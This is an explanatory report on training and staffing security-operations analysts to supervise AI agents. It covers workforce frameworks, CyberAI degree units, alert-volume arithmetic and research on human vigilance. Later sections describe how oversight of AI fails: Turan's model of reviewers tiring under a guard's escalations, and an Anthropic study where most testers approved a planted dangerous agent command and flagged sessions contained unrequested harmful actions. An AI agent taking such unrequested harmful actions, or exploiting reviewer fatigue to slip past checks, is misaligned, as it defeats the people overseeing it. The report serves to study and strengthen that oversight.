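A workforce framework is a shared catalogue of what different jobs involve, which colleges use to design security courses and employers use to write job advertisements. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, maintains the NICE Framework. If the catalogue leaves out supervising AI agents, the colleges and employers who rely on it can easily leave it out too.

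### How a framework shapes courses and jobs

NIST builds the NICE Framework from short statements. Task statements describe the work, while knowledge and skill statements describe what a person needs to know or be able to do to complete it (NIST, 2025). A work role combines all three. The University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0* reproduces the statements for the Incident Response role. One of its tasks is "Perform cyber defense incident triage", and the role also requires knowledge of authentication tools and skill in analysing log files. This knowledge and skill would be a good start on the Manchester case, where much of the evidence was in login records.

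A competency area groups knowledge and skills on one subject, such as AI security or cryptography. NIST (2024) calls competency areas "learner-focused" and work roles "work-focused". Because a competency area contains no tasks, a student can master one without anyone having specified which job uses it.

Employers can copy a role's tasks from the NICE Framework into a job advertisement. Course providers use the framework to show what their teaching is for, and the online catalogue of CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, links courses to parts of it. NCAE-C's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process For Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024) requires colleges that want National Security Agency (NSA) recognition for an AI security programme to name the three work roles most relevant to it, from the NICE Framework or its military counterpart. By naming these roles, a college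 declares that its graduates fit them.

### One skill, no task

NIST published the full list of knowledge and skill statements for its AI Security competency area on 3 December 2025. According to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), the list has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements for this list, and the rest already existed elsewhere in the framework.

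NIST also changed the area's description. The previous one, which CISA still reproduces, covered securing AI against attack, countering its malicious use and making sure it is "adequately contained where it is used". The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to gain the benefits while limiting the risks. The new description suits an analyst who works with an agent all day better, but it leaves out the only phrase about keeping AI within limits.

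At least one statement in the draft was directly about supervision. *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a Network Intelligence blog post by the security company's founder, K. K. Mookhey, quotes it as "Skill in identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations in AI-generated outputs". The other draft statements that Mookhey picks out cover topics such as poisoned training data, types of bias and prompt writing, and none is about overruling or stopping an AI system.

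The skill is probably in the final version, though NIST's summary of the release gives only totals. The draft numbered its new skills up to at least seven, and the final list has seven. However, the draft numbered its new knowledge statements up to at least 36, and the final list has 31, so NIST seems to have cut or merged some of the draft.

Even if the skill of spotting hallucinations survived, it would have no task attached to it. An analyst who is good at spotting them still needs an employer who makes checking the agent part of the job and allows time for it. Tasks are listed under work roles, and the two roles that best describe a SOC analyst are Incident Response and Defensive Cybersecurity. None of the 106 statements for Incident Response mentions AI. The 205 for Defensive Cybersecurity include knowledge of "new and emerging technologies", which is broad enough that it could cover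 agents or almost any other technology.

Two recent NIST releases added tasks to the NICE Framework, but none for supervising AI. The four new tasks in the December 2025 release were all for a role that investigates cybercrime. The 17 in *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released on 28 April, were all for a new role in supply-chain risk. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, wrote that NIST would add AI-related statements to existing and new roles as people use AI for security work. Her examples, improving data analysis and detecting anomalies on a network, were both uses of AI. She did not mention supervising AI, though it would be a natural addition.

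A hospital that copies the Incident Response role into a job advertisement will seek someone who can triage incidents and determine the causes of network alerts. If the hospital's AI agent does both, the advertisement describes work the agent already does. The hospital could add "review the agent's verdicts and correct the wrong ones", but its staff would have to think of that themselves.

The framework contains a partial model for such a task. People in the Digital Forensics role "Validate intrusion detection system alerts", which means checking whether a machine's alert was correct. NIST could extend this to an agent's verdicts, including those that dismiss an alert.

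### The NSA's CyberAI degrees

The NSA runs the National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C), a scheme that recognises college programmes in security. According to NCAE-C's *CyberAI Programs of Study* (2025), Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to tell the National Science Foundation to create scholarships in AI and explore whether the scheme should cover AI. This led to two programmes of study, Security of AI (protecting AI systems) and AI for Cybersecurity (using AI to protect other systems).

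Each programme consists of knowledge units, which are groups of related topics and learning outcomes. A college matches its own courses to the units, and students must take every matched course.

| Units | Security of AI | AI for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations, the same for both | Cybersecurity; IT systems; scripting and programming; mathematics; AI; machine learning; AI governance, law and ethics | The same seven |
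| Core | Computer science; advanced mathematics for AI; securing the AI lifecycle; machine learning algorithms; deep learning; adversarial learning | Basic networking; network defence; AI for security assessment |
| Optional, one of two | Model selection, evaluation and specification; risk management of AI | Defensive applications of AI; offensive applications of AI |

The tracks correspond to securing agents and using them, the two abilities that professional exams also cover best. No unit has supervision in its title, though a lecturer could discuss it under governance or defensive applications.

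An early draft of the units from June 2024, published by Harper College (2024), did list "human in the loop" as a topic under risk management of AI. The risk management unit is now optional, and only for students on the Security of AI track. A student preparing to work in a SOC would more naturally choose the AI for Cybersecurity track, which doesn't include it. Even a college that teaches the unit could skip "human in the loop", because NCAE-C requires colleges to match their courses to a unit's outcomes but only recommends its topics.

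Two of NCAE-C's sample outcomes for AI for Cybersecurity come fairly close. One is to understand solutions based on explainable AI, methods that show why a system produced its answer. An explanation might help a reviewer notice that the agent had relied on an old note about a Warsaw server. The other, from a sample course, is to evaluate how effective AI-based security tools are, but a student could show that a tool is right 98% of the time without having to find any of its errors.

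Two college courses, like GIAC's exam for automation engineers, focus more on building systems than on judging a finished investigation. At the University of Arizona, one of the recognised institutions, students in *CYBR 505* learn to design, implement, evaluate and harden AI systems that detect and respond to threats. Northern Virginia Community College (2026) offers a course that teaches future SOC staff to protect AI systems and automate detection and response.

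Colleges could add that practice to their courses. NCAE-C requires them to submit laboratory exercises and six pieces of student work from at least two courses. A lecturer could hand out cases that an AI agent has closed, some of them wrongly, and mark students on which verdicts they overturn and why. The programme's rules seem to allow this but don't require it.

Few students can take these degrees so far. By July 2026, the NSA had validated AI for Cybersecurity programmes at ten institutions and Security of AI programmes at three, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). Old Dominion University in Virginia has both, so 12 institutions have at least one. Expansion may be slow. Kaza, Taylor and colleagues point out in *CyberAI* that few teachers know both security and AI, and that colleges with little money may struggle to offer AI laboratories.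 Several of them led the work on the programmes, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

### A comparison from Singapore

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, sets out generative AI skills for users in its *Skills Framework for Infocomm Technology (ICT)*. Users should be able to compare different prompts and their outputs, judge which suit a given purpose, recognise problems with AI tools and follow standard troubleshooting procedures.

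Comparing outputs gives learners direct practice in judging them, and the American degree units offer little that is as direct. Troubleshooting is less useful for overseeing agents, because users can troubleshoot only the problems they notice, and no error message appears when an agent wrongly dismisses an alert. These are also general skills for people who use AI, and learning them would not teach anyone to recognise a malicious forwarding rule.

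### Slow courses and fast agents

The CyberAI team had six months to write units that can take years to mature. Kaza and colleagues put the time from first draft to release at under five months. Twelve specialists from nine institutions led the drafting, more than 200 people contributed, and AI assistants helped word the learning outcomes. Sixteen institutions then tried out the programmes between March and June 2025.

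Revision began almost at once. NSA experts sent comments in August and September 2025, the team compared them with results from the pilot colleges in spring 2026, and a workshop in March was meant to settle the new draft. The last step before the 2026 version is to align the units with the NICE Framework and the Defense Department's equivalent. This alignment is unlikely to add supervision of AI agents for the NICE roles that SOC analysts hold, because NIST has not written a task for it.

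Even with fast drafting, the whole path to a graduate is long.

| Step | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST lists what AI Security involves | March 2024, when it published a title and description | December 2025 | 21 months |
| The NSA and its partners create the CyberAI programmes | February 2024 | October 2025, the planned date of the first validations | 20 months |
| A student completes a four-year degree | Autumn 2026 | Summer 2030 | Nearly 4 years |
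| A college must match its courses to the units again | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |

In September 2024, NIST expected to publish its draft AI Security list for comment by early 2025, but its *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025) did not appear until 2 June. Old versions of the framework also stay in use because NIST lets people keep working from them. A college applying for NSA recognition may submit syllabuses up to three years old. Security tools change much faster, as Microsoft's frequent revisions of its exam for SOC analysts suggest. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, graduated into a job market where employers wanted people to supervise agents.

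The table somewhat overstates the delay. Lecturers can change their exercises without NSA approval, and colleges can update their paperwork before the five-year limit. Certificates and two-year degrees can also be recognised, so a working analyst need not wait until 2030. NIST has also sped up, publishing two releases in the five months to April 2026. In those releases it wrote 21 new tasks but assigned none to SOC analysts, so slow updates explain only part of the gap.

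### What lasts

A degree is supposed to remain useful after the tools in use during a student's studies have been replaced. Kaza and colleagues write that developments in AI often outpace academic publishing, while the foundations of mathematics and computer science do not. By this argument, colleges should teach how networks, accounts and logs work, and employers should train staff on current AI agents.

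Certifiers make a similar case for lasting foundations, and it is a good one for overseeing agents. The Incident Response role already includes much of what an analyst needs to recheck the Manchester case. The two networking units in AI for Cybersecurity, which come from the NSA's existing cyber defence degrees, may well help a future reviewer more than a unit on this year's AI tools would. A thorough grounding also matters more now that agents are taking over the triage that graduates used to practise on.

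Advanced mathematics for AI helps someone who will design or defend a model, but it won't help an analyst decide whether four refused login requests followed by an accepted one indicate an attack. A student who wants to supervise agents in a SOC would probably learn more from the track with less mathematics and more networking.

The argument also does not account for the omission of how people behave when they monitor machines. Bainbridge described the main difficulties in 1983. Automation bias and the loss of attention over a long watch have persisted through several generations of technology, so a course on them would not need rewriting for each new model. None of the CyberAI units has the subject in its title, and neither the Incident Response nor the Digital Forensics role includes a statement about it. Security lecturers could borrow from decades of material in aviation and process control.

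## How many agent actions one person can review

Even a graduate who knows how agents fail can review only 240 verdicts in an eight-hour shift if a proper check takes two minutes, and that assumes no breaks, phone calls or real attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how many alerts the SOC receives and whether the graduate checks as carefully at the end of the shift as at the start.

### Alerts per day

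Published figures for how many alerts an organisation receives each day differ by a factor of more than 40. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. The average organisation surveyed received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for another vendor, Prophet Security, in which the median was roughly 100 alerts a day and the mean near 1,000.

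A few very large organisations can pull a mean far above the median, which explains some of the difference. SOCs also count different things. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), experts who advised the study distinguished the alerts that individual tools produce from the alarms that a SIEM raises after combining several alerts. A SOC that counts alerts will report a much larger number than one that counts alarms. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) found no standard benchmark of alert volume.

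"Investigated" is used just as loosely. In the Ponemon survey, 37% of 4,330 alerts is about 1,600, or 229 for each of the seven people. Even if all seven work every day without a break, they have about two minutes for each alert. But Kohgadai puts the average thorough investigation at 75 minutes, and at that pace seven people would finish about 45 a day. Much of what Ponemon's respondents called investigation was probably closer to triage.

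On either definition, many alerts go unread. Prophet's respondents left 28% uninvestigated on average, and 60% said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Forty percent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts, so the recorded volumes may understate the load. Both vendors sell a remedy for overload, so their figures deserve some caution.

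The popular statistic that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts does not appear in Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), the published report of SANS's 2025 SOC survey. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) attributes the figure to that survey.

### How analysts learn to ignore alerts

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue with three measures: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. A team has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. Only the third measure necessarily involves analysts getting worse during a shift. A team of fresh analysts can still leave half its alerts undecided if it has too few analysts.

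Analysts cope by writing blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too much on the tool's severity score. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews with 21 people in seven SOCs, mostly in the UK, help explain why. One lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In most of these cases, though, the tool had correctly matched a pattern but the activity behind it was legitimate, which one interviewee called a "benign trigger".

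For example, one SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. The SOC could not turn the rule off, because a real attack would trigger it too. Each time an analyst correctly dismisses the alarm after a sale, they get more used to dismissing the same alarm that a real attack would set off.

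Analysts also lost trust in alarms that came without reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool.

Analysts who triage raw alerts get into the habit of dismissing them because that is nearly always right. People who review an agent that is right 98% of the time could get into the habit of approving its actions for the same reason. The interviews took place before SOCs had agents, so they can't show how strongly the habit carries over.

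### The staffing arithmetic

The SANS paper, which the AI vendor TandemTrace sponsored, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each alert takes 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. If an agent investigates every alert and people only check its verdicts, at two minutes each, the work takes 150 hours, or about 19 shifts. If they instead check 20 agent actions per alert, at 15 seconds each, it takes 375 hours, or about 47 shifts. At that rate, one person can check 1,920 agent actions in a shift, which covers only 96 alerts.

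| Work for each alert | Time per alert | Alerts per shift | Shifts for 100 alerts | Shifts for 1,000 | Shifts for 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's verdict | 2 minutes | 240 | 0.4 | 4 | 19 |
| Check 20 agent actions | 5 minutes | 96 | 1 | 10 | 47 |
| Investigate without an agent | 10 minutes | 48 | 2 | 21 | 94 |

A SOC needs more people than it has daily shifts, because alerts arrive seven days a week and most people work five. Covering 19 shifts a day takes about 26 people, and covering 47 takes about 66, before allowing for holidays and illness. Crowley's 2025 report put a typical SOC at ten full-time staff, who can fill about seven shifts a day. If all ten did nothing but check verdicts, they could spend about 46 seconds on each alert at 4,500 alerts a day, or 34 minutes at 100 a day.

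The argument that people can't keep up with reviewing agents' work looks very strong at 4,500 alerts a day but rather weak at 100. At the median volume in the Prophet survey, one analyst could spend two minutes on every verdict and finish in less than half a shift. Among respondents who already used AI in their SOC, 57% said that a person had to review every verdict before the alert was closed.

Volume makes the biggest difference between one SOC and another, but a manager can look up the volume. The most uncertain input is the time a proper check takes. There seem to be no published measurements of this, or of how long it takes to check a single agent action. The nearest substitutes are the estimates that Casoria and colleagues drew from their own experience and asked senior SOC practitioners to review. They assumed that 85% of alerts are of low severity, 13% medium and 2% high. Applying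 that mix to all 4,500 alerts changes the example as follows:

| Assumption in the example | Nearest estimate | Effect on the shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes to investigate an alert | 10, 30 or 60 minutes by severity; average 13.6 | 94 becomes 128 |
| 2 minutes to check a verdict | 2, 6 or 12 minutes for a person's own triage; average 2.7 | 19 becomes about 26 |
| 20 agent actions per alert | 5, 10 or 15 requests to the language model; average about 6 | 47 becomes about 14 |
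| 15 seconds to check an action | None | Unknown |

None of these substitutes fits perfectly. Triage is a different task from checking someone else's conclusion, and an agent may run several searches after one request to its model. The smaller number of actions would help reviewers a lot only if 15 seconds is enough. In the Manchester case, 15 seconds would let an analyst see that the agent had searched 30 days of the clerk's logins, but deciding whether 30 days was long enough could easily take longer.

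The time also depends on what the analyst checks. Checking only whether the evidence fits the verdict may well take two minutes. If the analyst also looks for evidence the agent missed, the check becomes more like a new investigation, and the SOC's workload rises back towards 94 shifts.

### Whether agents shorten the review

Companies that sell agents reasonably reply that gathering evidence takes most of an analyst's time and the agent has already done it. In the Manchester case, the analyst can see the two logins, the four refusals and the forwarding rule on one screen, without searching several systems. Presenting the evidence with the verdict also addresses the complaint of Alahmadi's interviewees that alarms came without explanations.

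Cutting ten minutes to two would save 80% of the time, but reported savings are much smaller. Casoria and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which analysts with an AI assistant worked 22–26% faster, and data from live operations in which AI use was associated with a fall of about 30% in the time to resolve an incident. In the Prophet survey, AI users reported that investigation time had fallen by about a third on average, and Prophet has no obvious reason to understate this. If each alert took a third less than ten minutes, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds, 4,500 alerts would still need about 63 shifts.

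The trial and the live data date from 2024, when analysts mostly asked an assistant for help with work they were doing themselves. An agent that completes the investigation itself may save considerably more time. Even so, two minutes is an optimistic assumption until someone measures it.

Wrong verdicts use up part of any saving. In the model that Casoria and colleagues built, the time a task takes with AI, as a share of the time it takes without, is:

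E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

E is the share of the AI's answers that are right. When an answer is right, the analyst spends a fraction η of the usual time, which includes checking it. When it is wrong, the analyst loses a fraction β of the usual time and then does the whole task by hand. The study uses 0.75 for both fractions. An alert that used to take ten minutes then takes seven and a half if the AI is right and seventeen and a half if it is wrong. With 92% accuracy, the average is 8.3 minutes. With 75% accuracy, it is ten minutes, so the AI saves no time. The study's accuracy figures come mostly from multiple-choice tests, often of models that are now obsolete, and a current agent may do better.

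The formula also assumes that analysts notice every wrong answer. An analyst who misses one finishes in 7.5 minutes instead of 17.5, so a SOC that judges its agent by minutes per alert will record the missed mistake as a ten-minute saving. Some of the time savings that SOCs report could come from missed mistakes, and no one could identify those from a survey about speed.

An agent can also increase the amount of work to check, because it opens alerts that nobody used to read. If the average organisation in the Ponemon survey gave all its alerts to an agent, it would have 2.7 results to review for every alert it used to investigate. Each review would have to take 63% less time than an investigation did to keep the workload the same. The organisation would get much better coverage, and the alerts that analysts used to skip may be simpler to check. Still, reviewing may occupy the whole team,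 even if a manager expected the agent to free up half of it.

The evidence an agent gathers helps a reviewer least when the agent has not gathered enough. When the agent relies on the old note about the Warsaw server, an analyst can read its short file in 20 seconds, but has to run the searches the agent skipped to catch the mistake.

Employers also have a financial reason to keep reviews short. Casoria and colleagues estimated how much a SOC could spend on introducing AI and still be confident of a profit. If analysts were involved in every task, even the most accurate models justified set-up costs of only about 10% of what the SOC spent on its analysts. If correct answers needed no human time, the figure rose to 80–90%. Most of the potential profit therefore comes from removing the review, so a SOC that bought an agent to save money will feel pressure to stop reviewing its work whether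 or not the agent is ready.

### When more review catches less

The staffing arithmetic treats the 240th check of a shift as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if it isn't. In the model, an AI agent proposes actions and a piece of software called a guard scores each for risk. The guard lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action is:

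r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and the capacity, C, is the number they can review before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a load of 25. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at a load of 35 and 20% at a load of 65, where it stays.

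Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% lets 42% through. Escalating more actions improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, because each escalation, even of a harmless action, uses up some of the reviewer's attention. If the guard escalates everything, the reviewer judges 125 actions and, in roughly the second half, catches only one in five of the dangerous ones. If the guard escalates 64%, the reviewer judges only 80, so a dangerous action that would have come up at a load of 60,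 where the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, might come up at a load of 50, where the chance is 50%.

The guard also makes mistakes, and nobody catches the dangerous actions it releases. At first it releases mostly harmless actions, and the reviewer, being less tired, catches more additional dangerous actions than the guard lets through. If the guard goes on to release riskier actions, it lets through dangerous ones that even a tired reviewer would sometimes have stopped. The safest share of actions to release is the point where releasing slightly more would let through as many additional dangerous actions as the fresher reviewer would catch.

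This result has the shape it does because the model assumes that reviewers tire. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would catch every dangerous action, and no smaller share could do better. Turan states that this is a modelling result and that no people took part. The capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are also assumptions, as is the steady decline of two points per review. In the model, the reviewer never recovers during a break, and a difficult case takes no more attention than an easy one.

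The actions, such as deleting files or releasing new software, came from coding agents and not from a SOC. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and labelled all 125 actions alone. To test how much the labels depended on opinion, Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, with one calling 87 actions safe and another 45. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, whereas a useful SOC agent would seldom be wrong. Turan's model therefore leaves out the vigilance decrement, which is the drop in detection when people keep watching for something rare.

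The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested something close to this. It showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. The 83% covers both real and false alarms, so it isn't the share of real problems they caught, but it makes perfect review seem unlikely. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers would let through more dangerous actions than the model predicts.

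The model is still a useful warning against assuming that more escalations always make an agent safer. Supporters of the redesign view can cite it as a reason to send people fewer cases, though it doesn't show which cases a SOC should choose. Supporters of training could reply that a course might raise a reviewer's capacity. In the table, doubling that capacity from 25 to 50 nearly halves the danger let through at the safest setting, which suggests that the increase would be well worth having.

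Hiring a second reviewer would also help. Turan did not model this, but the formula allows a rough calculation. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue and the guard escalated everything, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52% of them. Two such reviewers who each took half the queue would miss about 23%, because neither would review enough actions to fall to catching only one in five.

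Nobody seems to have measured how many verdicts from SOC agents one person can review reliably in a shift. A SOC could estimate its own limit by planting known mistakes at different points in a shift and comparing the early catch rate with the late one. If reviewers caught most of the mistakes in their first 60 verdicts and few after that, the SOC should plan for about 60 verdicts per person per shift, even though a shift has time for 240. Reviewing 4,500 alerts a day would then take 75 shifts instead of 19.

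## How often people catch automated mistakes

Tiredness, the cause in Turan's model, is only one reason reviewers miss mistakes. Experiments point to three: attention fades during a long watch, people search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, and they rely on answers a machine has already given. A SOC needs to know which of these it is dealing with, because a break may restore an analyst's attention but won't change how rare the agent's mistakes are.

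### Fading attention

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, measured the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection performance over time, on a task that resembles network monitoring. Twenty-four volunteers watched a screen of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. New entries appeared at the top, and volunteers had three seconds to press the space bar whenever one exactly matched an entry still on the screen.

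On average, the volunteers caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. Their attention therefore held up for half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge said it would, and then dropped. Pace made a bigger difference than time. Volunteers whose screens changed eight times a minute caught 89% of the matches overall, while those whose screens changed 16 times a minute caught 66%. The group with fast screens and few matches did worst, falling from 60% to 44%, but another group with equally fast screens and four times as many matches stayed at about 77% throughout. Each group had only six people, so these comparisons are rough.

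The three-second limit makes this experiment most relevant to live supervision. An approval request stays open, so an analyst can look away from it and check the mailbox record before deciding. The task also required no security knowledge.

In *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (2023), Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas found only three such laboratory tasks and thought all of them too simple. Analysts watch several screens, judge each alert in light of the others and work far longer than 40 minutes. The researchers then built a more realistic task with three screens. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023), they reported that performance improved over time when the task was at its hardest throughout, and declined when it grew steadily harder. The improvement may simply be due to practice, and the decline may be due to the rising difficulty as much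 as to tiredness. It is hard to predict from these experiments how quickly an analyst's attention would fade during a real shift.

### Mistakes that hardly ever occur

People can miss a target because it is rare, even when they have unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, traces it to visual search experiments that Wolfe and others published in 2005. When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one and stop searching sooner, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

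The most convincing demonstration on experts comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test cases to the everyday work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half the test cases showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so poor images can't explain those misses.

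Besides rarity, the two settings differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, because no patient's health depended on the answer. The result casts some doubt on the training view, because the radiologists were specialists with 5 to 30 years of experience, doing the work they had trained for.

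In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain.

A more accurate agent can leave an organisation better off even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts and a reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving eight. If a new version makes only five mistakes, at most five can get through, even if the reviewer catches none. The danger is that a manager will assume the reviewer still catches 60% and give the agent wider permissions on that basis.

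Specific kinds of mistake may be even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may similarly learn to notice an agent's usual mistakes, such as searching too short a period, and still miss the one case that depends on an old note about a Warsaw server.

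However, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, presented evidence that many of these misses are hasty responses, which people correct if the experimenter lets them. A SOC could easily give analysts a minute to take back an approval. This would help an analyst who clicked too fast, but not one who never thought to check whether the Warsaw server still existed.

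Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used the same kind of alert as the Manchester case. They recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and gave them a short guide to judging such alerts. Half of the 50 alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The typical participant in either group caught about 85% of the real alerts, and the groups did not differ significantly.

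Layman and Roden suggest that people start to miss more only when real attacks are very rare. In their harder condition, 14% of the alerts were real, but a good agent makes mistakes far less often than that. Even at 14%, the median participant was right about only 33% of the alerts they escalated, compared with 80% in the group with fewer false alerts, and took about 40% longer overall. After the same brief training, some participants caught every real alert and others caught fewer than a third.

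### Five wrong verdicts in a thousand

When mistakes are rare, a reviewer's objections are also less likely to be right. In a hypothetical example, an agent gives 1,000 verdicts, five of which are wrong. If the reviewer catches three of the five mistakes (60%) and wrongly objects to about 50 of the sound verdicts (5%), only about one objection in 18 is right.

The same reviewer would look much better with a worse agent:

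| Wrong verdicts in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 6% |

When a reviewer doubts the best agent's work and a colleague reinvestigates, the agent was right 17 times out of 18. The reviewer hears about each of these false alarms but probably never hears about the two missed mistakes. A reasonable person would conclude that their doubts are not worth much and start keeping them to themselves.

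Suppose the reviewer now objects only when fairly certain, so that mistaken objections fall from 5% to 1% of sound verdicts and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. About one objection in eight is then right, and colleagues are interrupted far less often, but the SOC catches one or two of the five mistakes instead of three.

Ranking reviewers by accuracy would make this worse, because someone who approves everything unread would rank above the original reviewer. That person would make the correct decision on 995 of the 1,000 verdicts, compared with about 948 for the original reviewer.

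The 50 mistaken objections may still be acceptable. If each objection takes ten minutes to settle, all 53 take almost nine hours, or about three hours for each mistake caught. Most companies would gladly spend three hours to get an intruder out of the payroll clerk's mailbox, but would be less willing to spend that long correcting the label on a harmless email.

### An answer already on the screen

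Automation bias adds to these problems because the reviewer starts from the machine's answer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. They report that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, note from the same research that complacency is stronger when a machine's reliability stays constant. One would therefore expect complacency in an analyst who has a phone to answer and three other cases open, and whose agent has been right all week.

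In the Manchester case, a verdict based on the old note explains the one fact that should make the analyst suspicious. To doubt the verdict, the analyst has to doubt what sounds like ordinary company knowledge.

The closest recent experiment involved programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent in an environment set up for the study. The agent asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

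Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment can't separate automation bias from the other two causes, because the testers faced a single bad request among many good ones and their attention may also have been fading. That matters little to an employer, since a SOC reviewer would face all three causes at once. It matters more that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, because an analyst who might cut off a hospital ward has more reason to read carefully. But the danger in the experiment was in the text of the request, whereas an analyst reviewing a wrong dismissal may have to notice a search that the agent never ran.

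Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers would have added little to that check. They refused only six commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937. The result strongly favors the redesign view, but it comes from the company that sells the agent, and the headline comparison doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless commands.

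Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that nobody had explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model graded the harm and users chose how actions were approved, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

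### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to the same announcement, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they review poorly, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%, while the reviewer who catches only 60% of the mistakes approves fewer, about 95%.

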